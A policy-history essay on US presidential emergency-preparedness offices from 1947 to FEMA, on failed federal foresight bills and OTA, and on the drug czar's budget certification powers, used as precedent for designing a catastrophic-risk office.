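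During that gap, Truman moved civil defense planning from the Department of Defense to the board, which had no civil defense experts. Steelman passed part of the work back to the Pentagon and gave wartime disaster relief to the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings and supplies for other agencies. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. About two weeks later a young congressman, John F. Kennedy, wrote to him, amazed that GSA had one person working full time on its assignment, who had been on loan from the board for the past week. San Francisco's mayor told a congressional committee that civil defense seemed to be "nothing more than a buck-passing operation".

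Truman had by then moved the board into the Executive Office through Reorganization Plan No. 4 of 1949. Such plans let a president rearrange agencies without an ordinary act of Congress, because they took effect unless Congress rejected them. In 1950 he used another plan to give the board's functions to its chairman, with the other members as the chairman's advisers. The board's formal structure was then much like that of Clarke's National Warning Office, but it still depended on other agencies to do the work, and they did very little.

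### The power to give orders

The Korean War led to a much stronger office. Truman (1950) created the Office of Defense Mobilization in *Executive Order 10193* on December 16, 1950, the day he proclaimed a national emergency. Its director could "direct, control, and coordinate all mobilization activities of the Executive Branch" and issue directives that other agencies had to carry out. The first director was Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

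None of the proposals for a catastrophic-risk office would give its head a general power to issue orders to other agencies. Truman granted such a power during a war, for a program already under way. A president seems unlikely to grant it for a disaster that may not happen for centuries.

For two and a half years, the Executive Office had a board studying future mobilization and a separate office running the current effort. Eisenhower (1953), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 3 of 1953*, called the separation "artificial". His plan abolished the board and gave its functions to a new agency, also called the Office of Defense Mobilization. It also gave the director the final decision on which strategic materials to stockpile and how much of each to buy. The secretaries of the military departments and of the Interior had previously made most of these decisions.

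The board had no current business and had trouble getting anyone's attention, which is some evidence for Eisenhower's view that planning and current work belong together. Clarke would keep them separate, and the next office did draw complaints that operations crowded out its planning.

### Civil defense joins the office and leaves it

A law of January 1951 set up a separate, independent agency for civil defense, the Federal Civil Defense Administration. In each of its first two years, the agency asked for $250 million to help states provide shelters, and Congress gave it nothing for that purpose.

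In 1952 Truman ordered every department to plan with the civil defense agency for an attack, and with the mobilization planners for keeping its essential functions going. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *New Civil Defense Program* (1961) that the departments "took the assigned responsibilities lightly" and never drew up full plans. The civil defense agency then assigned 33 broad areas of responsibility to seven departments and agencies, while the mobilization office issued 11 orders of its own. The committee thought these assignments were vague and badly supervised. Neither office had a master plan against which to measure progress.

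In his *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan of 1958*, Eisenhower (1958) concluded that the two agencies' work overlapped too much to divide between them. He also argued that this work went beyond any one department and that Congress should vest it in "no one short of the President". Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1958 transferred both agencies' legal powers to the president, who then delegated them to a single new office. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on disapproving the plan, but it took effect on July 1. Eight weeks later, Congress renamed the new office the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization.

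The merged office had about 1,700 staff, divided among Washington, an operating base in Battle Creek, Michigan, and eight regional offices. The House committee wrote that the office "still ranked low in official and public esteem" despite its high place in government, and that a large operating agency did not belong in the Executive Office. The office's next director, Frank Ellis, complained that civil defense operations distracted the staff from planning and coordinating.

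The office knew that agencies might ignore its assignments, so it drafted nine executive orders that would have the assignments come from the president. It cleared the drafts with the agencies concerned, but the orders never reached Eisenhower for signature. The director issued the first of them on his own authority on January 10, 1961, ten days before the administration left office.

Kennedy, now president, split up the office again. Executive Order 10952 of July 20, 1961, moved most civil defense work, including fallout shelters, to the Secretary of Defense, and about 1,000 employees moved with it. The rest became the Office of Emergency Planning, a small staff to advise and assist the president. The Pentagon had money, a national network of facilities and a secretary whose orders the military services had to obey. Congress soon appropriated four times as much for civil defense as it had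 for fiscal year 1960.

That increase is evidence against assuming that the White House is always the best location. Kennedy's personal appeal for civil defense and a surge in public interest also contributed to the increase. The program's high priority did not last. The Pentagon moved it down to the Department of the Army in 1964, and Yoshpe describes a downward trend in its appropriations during those years.

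In 1968 Congress renamed the planning office again, as the Office of Emergency Preparedness. The National Archives' *Records of the Office of Emergency Preparedness* gives the date of the law but no reason for the new name.

| Body | Years | Legal instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Resources Board | 1947–1953 | National Security Act of 1947; Reorganization Plan No. 4 of 1949 moved it into the Executive Office | Advise the president on mobilization |
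| Office of Defense Mobilization | 1950–1953 | Executive Order 10193 | Run mobilization during the Korean War |
| Second Office of Defense Mobilization | 1953–1958 | Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1953 | Combine current work with future planning |
| Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization | 1958–1961 | Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1958 | End the overlap with civil defense |
| Office of Emergency Planning | 1961–1968 | Executive Order 10952; act of September 22, 1961 | Move civil defense to the Pentagon and keep a small presidential staff |
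| Office of Emergency Preparedness | 1968–1973 | Act of October 21, 1968 | Change of name |

### What the director could do

After the split, Congress capped the office's Washington staff at 310, and the administration planned for about 100 more in the field. The House committee thought 300 or 400 people in all would be ample. It also noted that the office had "no significant statutory powers in its own right", because the 1958 plan had given those powers to the president. Kennedy's budget director expected the office's influence to be proportional to how well it did its job.

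Kennedy set out the director's job in *Executive Order 11051* (1962). Much of the order directs the holder to "advise and assist the President", but it also granted some firmer powers. The director could require data and progress reports from any federal agency. A catastrophic-risk office could use that power to find out whether anyone had acted on its warnings. In the first stage of a national emergency, the director would have decided which programs received scarce resources. The order gave the director no power over agencies' ordinary budgets.

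The director also sat on the National Security Council, a seat that the 1958 plan carried over from the mobilization office. This let the director raise preparedness with the president and the secretaries of state and defense without first persuading the national security adviser to raise it. Most of today's proposals would at best put a coordinator on the council's staff.

To give an agency a duty, the office advised the president, who then signed an executive order. In February 1962, for instance, Kennedy (1962) told the Postmaster General to help develop a national emergency registration system. Another of his orders required plans for power, fuel and minerals, and cooperation with the office on policies including rationing. Because these orders came from the president, they avoided the weakness of the 1950s assignments. But the House committee pointed out that an agency could then say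 it answered to the president and not to the office.

On stockpiles, the director decided which materials were critical and told GSA what to buy, store and sell. The director could also release materials after an enemy attack. *Executive Order 11490* (1969) still had GSA run the stockpile under the office's policy guidance.

Continuity planning meant ensuring the government could still function after an attack. The office worked on lines of succession, safe storage of records and alternate workplaces. It drafted emergency laws and orders in advance and planned a reserve of people who could fill executive jobs. It also advised states on similar measures.

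The office regularly handled disaster relief. Its director exercised the president's authority under a 1950 law on federal help for states and localities in major disasters. The office also investigated whether imports threatened national security, which fit its concern with wartime supplies.

### The 1971 wage and price freeze

On August 15, 1971, Nixon froze nearly all wages, prices and rents for 90 days to stop inflation. A cabinet-level Cost of Living Council made the rules, and OEP had to administer and enforce them. Time (1971) described the office as "decidedly unprepared" and reported that its director, General George Lincoln, was on his ranch near Denver when the White House called.

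Nixon had chosen OEP partly because it was small. As a young lawyer in 1942, he had worked at the Office of Price Administration and disliked its bureaucracy. That office had 63,000 paid employees at its peak, Time's *The Economy* recalled. OEP had about 300. Financial History (2021) considers the choice rational because OEP's staff were used to working with other agencies in emergencies and already had field offices. Lincoln could also draw on the resources of any federal or state agency. He used the tax service, which had 360 offices, mostly in cities, and an agricultural service with 2,019 offices in rural areas.

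The Economic Report of the President's *Inflation Control Under the Economic Stabilization Act* (1972) reports that about 2,500 tax-service employees helped at least part-time. The government received about a million inquiries, roughly 11,000 a day, and nearly 50,000 complaints of violations, most of them unfounded. Tax-service staff made more than 85,000 spot checks and found over 90 percent compliance. About 200 cases went to OEP's regional offices after violators refused to comply, and eight had reached court by the end of the freeze.

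The same report calls the administration of the freeze "outstandingly effective". The White House was evaluating its own work, and people may have complied because they liked the policy. But the figures show that a small office could run a national program at very short notice by borrowing other agencies' staff.

Conditions were unusually favorable, though, because the president wanted the freeze, everyone could see that it had begun, and the basic rule was simple. A coordinator asking the same agencies to lend staff for a danger that might never materialize would have a harder time. OEP's duties also included planning for emergency economic controls, but the administration could prepare almost nothing for this freeze because news of the preparations might have sent prices up.

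### Hurricane Agnes

Hurricane Agnes struck in June 1972, a few months before a presidential election, and flooded much of Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania. OEP was the federal agency responsible for the response. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer recalls that Lincoln authorized the head of the Corps to do whatever was necessary and asked mainly to be told about major decisions beforehand. The two generals knew each other well, and the officer thought this freedom let the Corps move quickly.

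The recovery went less smoothly. Nixon (1972) invited 500 mayors and other local leaders to a conference in Washington, and had the vice president and Frank Carlucci, the deputy director of OMB, preside over it. On August 9, George Romney, the Housing and Urban Development secretary, visited Pennsylvania and was surprised by an angry reception. At a White House briefing the next day, Carlucci led the presentation and called on OEP's director as one of several experts. On August 12, Nixon put Carlucci in charge of relief and recovery, according to the Nixon Foundation (2022).

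In a major natural disaster, the kind of emergency it knew best, OEP was therefore displaced by a budget official. The episode suggests that a coordinator's formal position matters less than the president's confidence. Carlucci went to Pennsylvania as Nixon's personal representative, and few agencies would want to offend the deputy head of the office that reviewed their budgets. His selection doesn't prove that OEP had failed, since he came from Wilkes-Barre and was an obvious choice in an election year.

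### Nixon's case for closing the office

Nixon sent Congress a plan to abolish OEP on January 26, 1973. In his message, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), he argued that the Executive Office should concentrate on making policy and checking that agencies carried it out, and leave the agencies to run programs. The plan also abolished the White House science office and a council on space policy.

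Nixon also argued that OEP had succeeded so well, especially under Lincoln, that the other agencies could now take full responsibility for preparedness. Lincoln had retired earlier that month. Nixon expected to save more than $2 million a year by closing the science office and the space council, but he gave no figure for OEP.

| Function | Arrangement after July 1, 1973 |
|---|---|
| Preparedness and relief for civil emergencies and disasters | Department of Housing and Urban Development |
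| Continuity of civil government after a military attack | GSA, with policy guidance from the National Security Council |
| Stockpiles and resource mobilization | GSA, with the same guidance |
| Investigations of imports | Treasury Department |
| Declarations of major disasters | President, as before |
| Rapid coordination between agencies | Executive Office, under a presidential assistant |
| Director's seat on the National Security Council | Abolished |

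The House committee had already made much the same argument about the Executive Office when it criticized the 1,700-person office of 1958. But Kennedy had since moved most of the operating staff to the Pentagon, and a 300-person office that mainly coordinated the work of others was close to what the committee had asked for. In 1961 the committee had written that the office's "future is assured", because presidents need expert staff to coordinate preparedness.

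Nixon's claim that the departments were ready is harder to accept. The Department of Housing and Urban Development might well have become good at disaster relief, although it was an awkward choice less than six months after Romney's visit to Pennsylvania. But that would not have made the Treasury or the Pentagon follow its direction. Nixon partly conceded this by keeping rapid coordination between agencies in the Executive Office, but he gave it to an assistant whose main job was executive management, so nobody there would work full time on preparedness between emergencies.

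A House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on February 26, 1973, but Congress let it take effect. In 1976 Congress reversed part of the plan by creating a new White House science office, today's OSTP, but it did not create one for emergency preparedness.

### From scattered duties to FEMA

For the next six years, three organizations divided most of the old work, as the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization* shows. The housing department handled disaster assistance, GSA planned for mobilization and general preparedness, and the Pentagon kept civil defense.

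Yoshpe covers part of this period under the heading "Confused State of Federal Emergency Preparedness." A congressional panel reviewed civil defense, and the Joint Committee on Defense Production held hearings. Later in the decade, the administration commissioned studies from the Pentagon and the National Security Council and set up a reorganization project. In 1979 FEMA took over the main functions of all three organizations. The president created FEMA with the same kind of authority that Nixon had used to close OEP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*.

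Agnes probably contributed too. After the storm, Romney recommended that Nixon order a review of the national preparedness programs. NRDC's *50 Years After Hurricane Agnes* suggests that FEMA may be one of the hurricane's biggest legacies. Kneeland's *Playing Politics with Natural Disaster* also connects Agnes to FEMA. In his account, Nixon used generous relief to win voters in New York and Pennsylvania, then cut benefits after the election and pushed more responsibility onto states and localities. The connection can't have been very direct, since Nixon's first major reorganization after the storm spread the federal duties more widely.

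FEMA put preparedness back under one director, but outside the White House. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, it also ran programs that OEP had not, including flood insurance and the Emergency Broadcast System. Its director did not get the seat on the National Security Council that OEP's director had held. FEMA was therefore better at bringing scattered programs together than at getting cabinet departments to cooperate.

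### How well the precedent fits

Some of OEP's work would be useful in almost any global catastrophe. After a pandemic or a supervolcanic eruption, the government would have to replace officials who had died, find scarce materials and decide who needed them most. The 1962 order made one director responsible for planning all this. By comparison, S. 4488 would have required only a report on continuity, and Congress dropped that requirement.

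The office is a weaker model for preventing catastrophes. It planned for what would happen if diplomacy and deterrence failed, while other parts of government were responsible for preventing that failure. That division made some sense for nuclear war, but much of the useful work on engineered pathogens or advanced AI has to come before a catastrophe, so a coordinator would need some influence over research, regulation or spending on safety. OEP had a research program on emergency resources but no authority to make dangerous research safer.

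The line of emergency offices lasted 23 years, through three changes of party in the White House, which is a respectable record for a presidential staff office. Being in the Executive Office didn't protect OEP, and may have made it easier to close, because Nixon wanted a smaller Executive Office.

A new office might be safer from that method. The Congressional Research Service says the president's reorganization authority expired at the end of 1984. Unless Congress renews it, a president who wants to abolish an office created by statute has to ask for a new law. A drafter could add protection by giving duties directly to the office. The 1958 plan gave them to the president.

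Yoshpe thought the greatest obstacle to civil defense over three decades was indifference and neglect by presidents and Congress, and the tight budgets that resulted. Better drafting would not fix that, since even the National Security Resources Board, which Congress had created by statute, went 16 months without a full-time chairman.

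## Bills for a federal office to study long-range trends

The White House emergency offices prepared mainly for nuclear war, a known danger. A body responsible for catastrophic risk would also have to notice dangers while they are still developing. This is foresight, the organized study of long-range trends and possible futures to inform decisions today. Since 1969, presidents and members of Congress have tried several times to create a permanent foresight office in the executive branch. The only one that opened closed within about a year, and Congress passed none of the main bills to create another.

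Lindsey Grant, a former State Department official and NSC staff member, wrote a detailed history of the early attempts. Grant (1988), in *Foresight and National Decisions*, divides foresight into making forecasts that cut across separate subjects and getting those forecasts to people who are about to make a decision. He wanted the government to do much more of both, but he strongly criticized his own side's bills, most of which dealt with making forecasts and neglected getting them to decision-makers.

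### Nixon's research staff

On July 13, 1969, the Nixon White House announced "a small, highly technical staff" that would collect data on social needs and project social trends. According to the Nixon Library's *FG 6-13 National Goals Research Staff*, the staff worked under Leonard Garment, a special consultant to the president, and kept in touch with Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of Nixon's domestic advisers.

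The National Goals Research Staff was supposed to forecast developments, estimate how a change in one area would affect others, and work out which sets of national goals the country could afford. Almost 20 years later, Grant still thought this was a very good mandate. The staff worked in the Executive Office of the President, where most later advocates wanted to put a foresight office.

The staff published one report, *Toward Balanced Growth*, on July 4, 1970. Grant considers the report good but says that political infighting destroyed the staff before it had influenced any national decision. Its mandate did not require agencies to show it draft policies or reply to its findings.

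### A duty for House committees

The House of Representatives made foresight a duty of its committees when it reorganized them through H. Res. 988, which the *Rules of the House of Representatives* dates to October 8, 1974. Since 1975, the rules have required each standing committee to study "future research and forecasting on subjects within its jurisdiction" on a continuing basis, according to First Branch Forecast's *Foresight* (2020). Only the House can enforce this requirement, and First Branch Forecast finds that Congress has lagged behind the executive branch in using foresight.

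Some committees held "foresight" hearings on subjects such as small business, aging and water resources. The Wilson Center described a group of specialists who helped committee staff find witnesses and prepare questions for these hearings. In 1976, members of Congress founded the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which claimed more than 100 members from both parties at its height, according to LittleSis' *Congressional Clearinghouse for the Future*.

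A committee can act on a forecast by writing a bill or questioning an agency head. But most of its members face election within two years, and the rule gives them no reason to spend time on a problem 20 years away.

### Global 2000

In May 1977 President Carter asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, to study how the world's population, resources and environment would change by the end of the century. He gave them one year, but *The Global 2000 Report to the President* came out in 1980. It projected that, if trends continued, the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and more vulnerable to disruption.

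The report attracted a great deal of attention. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a hostile account, attributes this to the report's status as the official position of the US government. Its methods were weaker than its reputation suggested. Grant says the report mostly extended recent trends in technology, economic growth, trade and political stability. Its own staff found that agencies' forecasting models rested on inconsistent assumptions.

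In January 1981, just before Carter left office, officials published a sequel that called for a permanent coordinating unit, preferably in the Executive Office. The unit would have had about 20 staff and $6 million a year to follow long-term trends and recommend action to the president. The Reagan administration did not create it.

The influence of the two reports is hard to judge. Grant found almost no firm government decisions that came from *Global 2000*, although he thought it had helped draw attention to acid rain. The Heritage Foundation complained that officials had quietly carried out many of the sequel's recommendations. Both could be right if agencies adopted the ideas they already liked.

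Reagan's officials set up a Global Issues Work Group instead, with members from the main environmental and resource agencies. It first met in January 1982. A cabinet-level council discussed its work only once, in March 1983, and afterward the group had to proceed by consensus. Members drafted 26 papers on particular issues but never gave final clearance to any of the combined versions. The National Science Foundation was almost the only agency that would work on the paper about improving foresight. The group met twice in 1984.

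This is a discouraging precedent for the interagency committee in S. 4488, the 2022 bill, whose members would also have had agencies to protect.

### The Critical Trends Assessment Act

In 1983 Representatives Albert Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, and Newt Gingrich, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Critical Trends Assessment Act (H.R. 3070). It would have created an Office of Critical Trends Analysis in the Executive Office of the President, with $5 million a year in funding.

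The office would have published a report every four years on critical trends and "alternative futures" over the next 20 years. It would have covered their economic, technological, political, environmental, demographic and social causes and consequences, how government policies affected them, and the information behind the conclusions. Congress would have responded with reports every two years. A commission of public and private members would have advised the office.

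The office would also have reviewed existing federal laws, regulations and programs for their long-term effects. It would have had to invite official comments from the agencies concerned and include them in its reports to the president. Grant saw this review as the most important power in the bill. A director with access to the president might have used it effectively, but Grant thought it more likely that department heads would treat the office as an annoying critic and push it aside, because the bill did not require anyone to send it policy papers before a decision.

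Gore (1985) complained in *Government foresight* that the government was borrowing from the future to deal with problems from the past when it should have been working out what lay ahead. His argument was appealing, but few people outside Congress lobbied for the idea.

H.R. 3070 died in the House Government Operations Committee, whose chairman, Jack Brooks, had shown no interest in foresight. Grant thought the sponsors might have done better by mentioning energy policy, because the Speaker could then have sent the bill to John Dingell's friendlier energy committee as well. (The House had first allowed a bill to go to several committees in the same 1974 reform.)

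Gore moved to the Senate and introduced the bill there as S. 1031 on April 30, 1985 (GovInfo, *Gore, Albert, Jr. (a Senator from Tennessee)*). On the same day, two Senate panels held a joint hearing on the government's foresight, published as the U.S. Senate's *Global foresight capability of U.S. government* (1986). Gore then met supporters to see whether they could organize a campaign, but got little help. Gingrich and Kenneth MacKay, a Florida Democrat, reintroduced the House version, though a legislative assistant in Gingrich's office did not know he had. Neither the Senate bill nor the House bill passed.

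Gore tried again with S. 1345 on July 18, 1989, according to GovInfo. The Christian Science Monitor's *Let's Avoid an 'Official' Version of the Future* describes essentially the same design, with a White House office, a report every four years and $5 million a year. This bill did not become law either.

### The competing bills

The Global Resources, Environment and Population Act, which Senator Mark Hatfield and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced on April 12, 1983, would have made a stable population a national goal and told agencies to interpret federal law accordingly. A cabinet-level council would have produced projections and overseen the agencies' compliance.

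The House bill had 50 co-sponsors and received a hearing in July 1984. Russell Peterson, a former director of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, doubted that a cabinet-level council would work and preferred a coordinating point in an existing White House office. Grant objected that the council would have sweeping authority but no staff of its own. It would have depended on the agencies it was supposed to supervise, and "their instinct would be to starve it". The 1987 version dropped the council and called for a report from the Council on Environmental Quality every three years.

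Two other measures, both less ambitious, did not pass. A 1984 bill from James Scheuer would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to report every year on environmental monitoring. Nicholas Mavroules sponsored a resolution urging the executive branch to improve its projections, without specifying how.

The Hatfield bill lasted longest, and Grant attributed this to steady support from Zero Population Growth, a campaigning group. He also thought that a bill dealing only with process would meet less opposition if it reached a vote. Catastrophic-risk proposals may face the same difficulty, because the subjects that attract committed supporters also attract committed opponents.

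### Fear of an official future

The economist Julian Simon attacked both the Hatfield and Gore bills in *Global Foresight Bills* (1984), written for the Heritage Foundation. He argued that government forecasts were no more accurate than private ones but that people gave them more weight, so their mistakes did more harm. He blamed Energy Department forecasts of rising oil prices for misleading airlines and aircraft makers. Lumber companies had contracted for government timber at high prices after federal experts predicted shortages, and then timber fell to a quarter of its peak price.

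Simon also thought that a government office would hide disagreement. He expected its staff to share the same information and talk each other out of extreme views, and their superiors to edit what remained. He cited Gerald Barney, the director of *Global 2000*, who said he had considered one of its key statements incorrect but could not get it corrected. Simon preferred to commission university scholars and professional organizations, which he estimated would cost perhaps $100,000 a year.

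Simon worried more that forecasting would turn into planning. Peterson had told a House subcommittee that advocates used the phrase "foresight capability" because many people associated government planning with communism. Simon took this as evidence that some advocates wanted more control over land, industry and family size than they admitted. The fear was reasonable for the Hatfield bill, which set a population goal, but the Gore bill set no such goal and gave its office no power to issue instructions.

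The *Christian Science Monitor* column was friendlier to long-term thinking but still opposed Gore's office. It doubted that $5 million would buy more than a superficial survey of everything that might happen. It also warned that the office might make it harder to justify the dozens of small government units already studying particular trends, and that an official forecast could favor whatever future suited current policy.

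These objections are strongest for prices and resources, where many companies make their own forecasts and lose money when they are wrong. They are weaker for catastrophic risk, because few companies have a financial reason to forecast a disaster that would leave nobody to pay them. But Simon was right that a single official figure can hide much disagreement. The 2022 Act could create this problem because it calls for an estimate of total risk. DHS's use of RAND is close to what Simon recommended, and for nuclear war RAND reported the whole range of published estimates.

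Simon feared that a foresight office would have too much influence, while Grant feared that it would have too little. *Global 2000* gives some support to both fears, since it received enormous publicity but led to few identifiable decisions.

### What Congress built for itself

Congress had more success with an office of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A bipartisan board of senators and representatives oversaw it. Over more than two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

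Committees could use this work directly when writing laws. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* says that a 1990 study of drug treatment and HIV informed that year's AIDS Prevention Act. The center, which admires OTA, also credits a 1994 study of oil-fire smoke in Kuwait with preparing the way for a 1998 veterans' law. That connection seems looser, because the law passed three years after OTA closed.

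Critics considered the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) redundant or partisan. The journalist Donald Lambro, quoted by Bunk, called its studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". A 1977 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, however, found that OTA had made significant contributions. In the 1980s, OTA angered supporters of Reagan's missile-defense program by warning that the program offered little assurance of protecting the country from a Soviet attack.

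OTA closed on September 29, 1995, after Congress stopped funding it. The cut was part of a balanced-budget drive by House Speaker Gingrich, who had sponsored the Critical Trends Assessment Act a decade earlier but did not defend OTA.

Members of Congress have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *Legislation to Revive OTA Focuses on Science Advice to Congress* (Physics Today, 2001) describes a 17-line bill in which Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, asked for $20 million a year for six years. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats endorsed a request for $6 million, and Mark Takano's office said he looked forward to reintroducing a bill (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). In *The Congressional Futures Office*, Tudor and Warner (2019) proposed a successor to OTA with a more modern design.

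GAO set up a Center for Strategic Foresight in 2018. It had been interested in the subject since at least 2006, when its head, the Comptroller General, spoke of the need to plan for an influenza pandemic like that of 1918. The center can benefit from GAO's staff and its reputation with both parties, and would probably be harder to close than a free-standing office.

None of these offices can give an agency an order. They belong to the legislative branch, and even Congress as a whole can change what an agency must do only by passing a law, which normally needs the president's signature. The Supreme Court applied this principle to GAO in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), holding that Congress could not give the Comptroller General a deciding role in spending cuts across the executive branch because Congress can remove that official. GAO can still investigate and make recommendations, and an agency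 head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them, but the agency can reply that it has done nothing.

### Recent bills

Bills from this decade have been narrower than Gore's. The Global Technology Leadership Act, from Senators Michael Bennet and Todd Young among others, would create an Office of Global Competition Analysis. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Assess US Competitiveness in Emerging Technologies* says the office would combine intelligence and commercial data to judge whether the United States is ahead of rivals such as China in technologies including artificial intelligence. It would look for threats to American leadership rather than to civilization, although the same data might help with both. The office does not appear to exist yet.

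In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, released another draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026). It would establish GAO's existing science and technology assessment office in law. The commission aims to give every congressional office and committee access to unbiased analysis, according to its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026). The fact sheet listed the draft as available for introduction in both chambers, so it still needed sponsors.

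That draft would protect an office that already works for Congress, but it would not give anyone in the executive branch a duty to look ahead. Clarke's National Warning Office would create that duty, as would some versions of a national risk register, a regularly updated list of the main dangers to the country.

### From a report to a decision

For a trend report to affect a decision, someone with authority has to read it before deciding. It also helps if that person has to respond to it and faces some penalty for not responding. Most of the proposals provide for a reader but not for a required response or a penalty.

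| Proposal or requirement | Intended reader | Who has to answer | Legal consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Goals Research Staff, 1969 | President | Nobody | None |
| House committee duty, 1974 | The committees themselves | Nobody | None |
| *Global 2000*, 1980 | President | Nobody | None |
| Hatfield bill, 1983 | President and Congress | Agency heads, by removing obstacles to the population goal | Probably lawsuits |
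| Critical Trends Assessment Act, 1983–1989 | President and Congress | Congress, with its own reports; agencies may comment | None |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Congress | Nobody | None |
| GAO's foresight center, 2018 | Congress | Agency heads, if GAO makes formal recommendations | None, though Congress can ask why |
| 2022 Act's assessment | Four committees of Congress | Nobody | None |

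In 1981 Reagan's staff began a series of briefings on social, demographic and economic trends. According to a review that Grant quotes, the briefings appeared to influence several decisions directly, but the organizers had trouble getting onto the president's calendar and prepared nothing for other officials. The project had nearly died out by the spring of 1982. A foresight office would influence more decisions if it also wrote for the budget examiners and deputy secretaries who prepare the president's options.

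A requirement to respond can also become a formality. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 required the executive branch to set economic goals and report every year on its efforts to lower unemployment and inflation and balance the budget. Grant thought the act's record showed how little a law can do when the administration does not share its goals.

Grant's preferred model was the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. It requires an agency to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects before taking a major action, to consult other agencies with relevant expertise, and to describe the alternatives. The agency is free to choose any of the alternatives, but opponents can sue if the statement is inadequate, and a court can hold up the project. The same law created the Council on Environmental Quality, which published an annual report. Grant thought the required statements had done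 far more than the council or its report to make agencies consider the environment.

This model has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. Agencies wrote careful statements for highways, where somebody was ready to sue, but much less careful ones for major policies such as Carter's energy plan. The number of statements fell from 2,036 in 1973 to 549 in 1985. Grant expected future administrations to resist any foresight law that allowed more lawsuits.

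A more basic problem, which Livermore found in the White House's review of regulations, is that the duty begins only when an agency proposes to do something. An agency that never stockpiles a vaccine or plans for a supervolcano doesn't have to write a statement, so opponents have none to challenge. To close this gap, a law would have to make the trend report itself start the process. Each serious finding could go to a named official, who would have to reply publicly by a fixed date, saying what the agency will do or why it will do nothing.

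A published refusal would at least give Congress and the press something specific to question. For an agency that sends no reply, the law would need a penalty that does not depend on a lawsuit. That penalty would most likely involve the budget, since every agency has to request money each year.

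## Legal powers of the drug and cyber coordinators

Congress has already given one White House official, the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), the power to penalize departments over their budgets. The director, often called the drug czar, can formally declare that a department is requesting too little money to do its part against illegal drugs. The National Cyber Director, a post created in 2021, has a similar coordinating role for computer security but can only advise departments about their budgets.

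Congress created the posts of drug and cyber coordinator by law, and both are in the Executive Office of the President. It also created a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction and a pandemic office by law. Neither the drug nor the cyber coordinator runs the departments that do most of the work. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2022), the federal drug control budget for fiscal year 2022 was $39 billion, spread over more than a dozen agencies, while the drug office had 65 authorized full-time positions.

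### How budget certification works

Budget certification is a legal power to judge whether an agency's proposed spending on a problem is adequate. The drug director judges each request against the National Drug Control Strategy, which the director also writes. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* sets out the steps.

By July 1 each year, the director sends department heads recommendations for their next budget and the four after it. Each agency must send its drug budget request to the director at the same time as to its own superiors, before OMB sees it. If an activity also has other purposes, the agency must estimate what share of the cost counts as drug control and show its calculation.

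The director replies in writing, either confirming that the request is adequate or describing the funding levels and specific initiatives that would make it adequate. The agency head must include any such funding and initiatives in the budget submission to OMB. The agency must also attach a statement of what it changed and how the changes would affect its other work, and Congress later receives this statement.

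The director then checks whether the agency followed the director's instructions and sends congressional committees a written decision certifying or "decertifying" the submission. The committees also get the director's recommendations, so they can compare them with the agency's request.

OMB can still cut the money, even though the law makes the agency request it. OMB reviews every agency's submission and returns its preliminary decisions, a step known as passback. An agency can appeal to OMB and then to the president, but the law doesn't require either to approve the request. The director serves at the president's pleasure and so can hardly keep objecting after the president has decided.

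Other powers apply after Congress has appropriated the money:

- An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to shift more than $5 million, or more than 10 percent of a program, to another use. If the director doesn't answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved. The agency head can appeal a refusal to the president.
- The director can transfer up to 3 percent of an agency's drug money to another agency, but only if both agency heads agree.
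- The director can issue a "fund control notice" that specifies when an agency must spend its money and on which activities. The notice can't contradict an appropriation or other statute. An official who disobeys it risks suspension without pay or dismissal.

### The Pentagon's refusal in 1997

The best-documented test of certification was the fiscal year 1999 budget, which agencies prepared during 1997. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) found that the office issued decisions on 14 departments and agencies, covering about 93 percent of the proposed drug budget, and certified 13 of them. Three of the 13 had not submitted complete budgets. The office certified the State Department's request despite calling it only "minimally" adequate.

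The exception was the Department of Defense, which planned to spend $809 million on drug control. The director, Barry McCaffrey, wanted another $141 million, more than half of it to reduce coca production in the Andes. The Defense Secretary replied that the amounts were excessive and that the department needed new authority from Congress for some of the Andean work. McCaffrey refused certification in November and wrote to senior officials and members of Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight* called the refusal "unprecedented".

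In mid-December the Pentagon said it would support more money and settled with OMB on $883 million, which gave McCaffrey about half of the increase he wanted. Congress later raised the total to $937 million, close to his original figure of $950 million.

The 1988 act already required department heads to comply with the director's recommendations before they submitted their budgets to OMB. The Pentagon had an excuse, because it normally finished its budget in late December and had sent the drug office only a preliminary version. Despite the legal duty, McCaffrey had to appeal to OMB and the president to settle the dispute.

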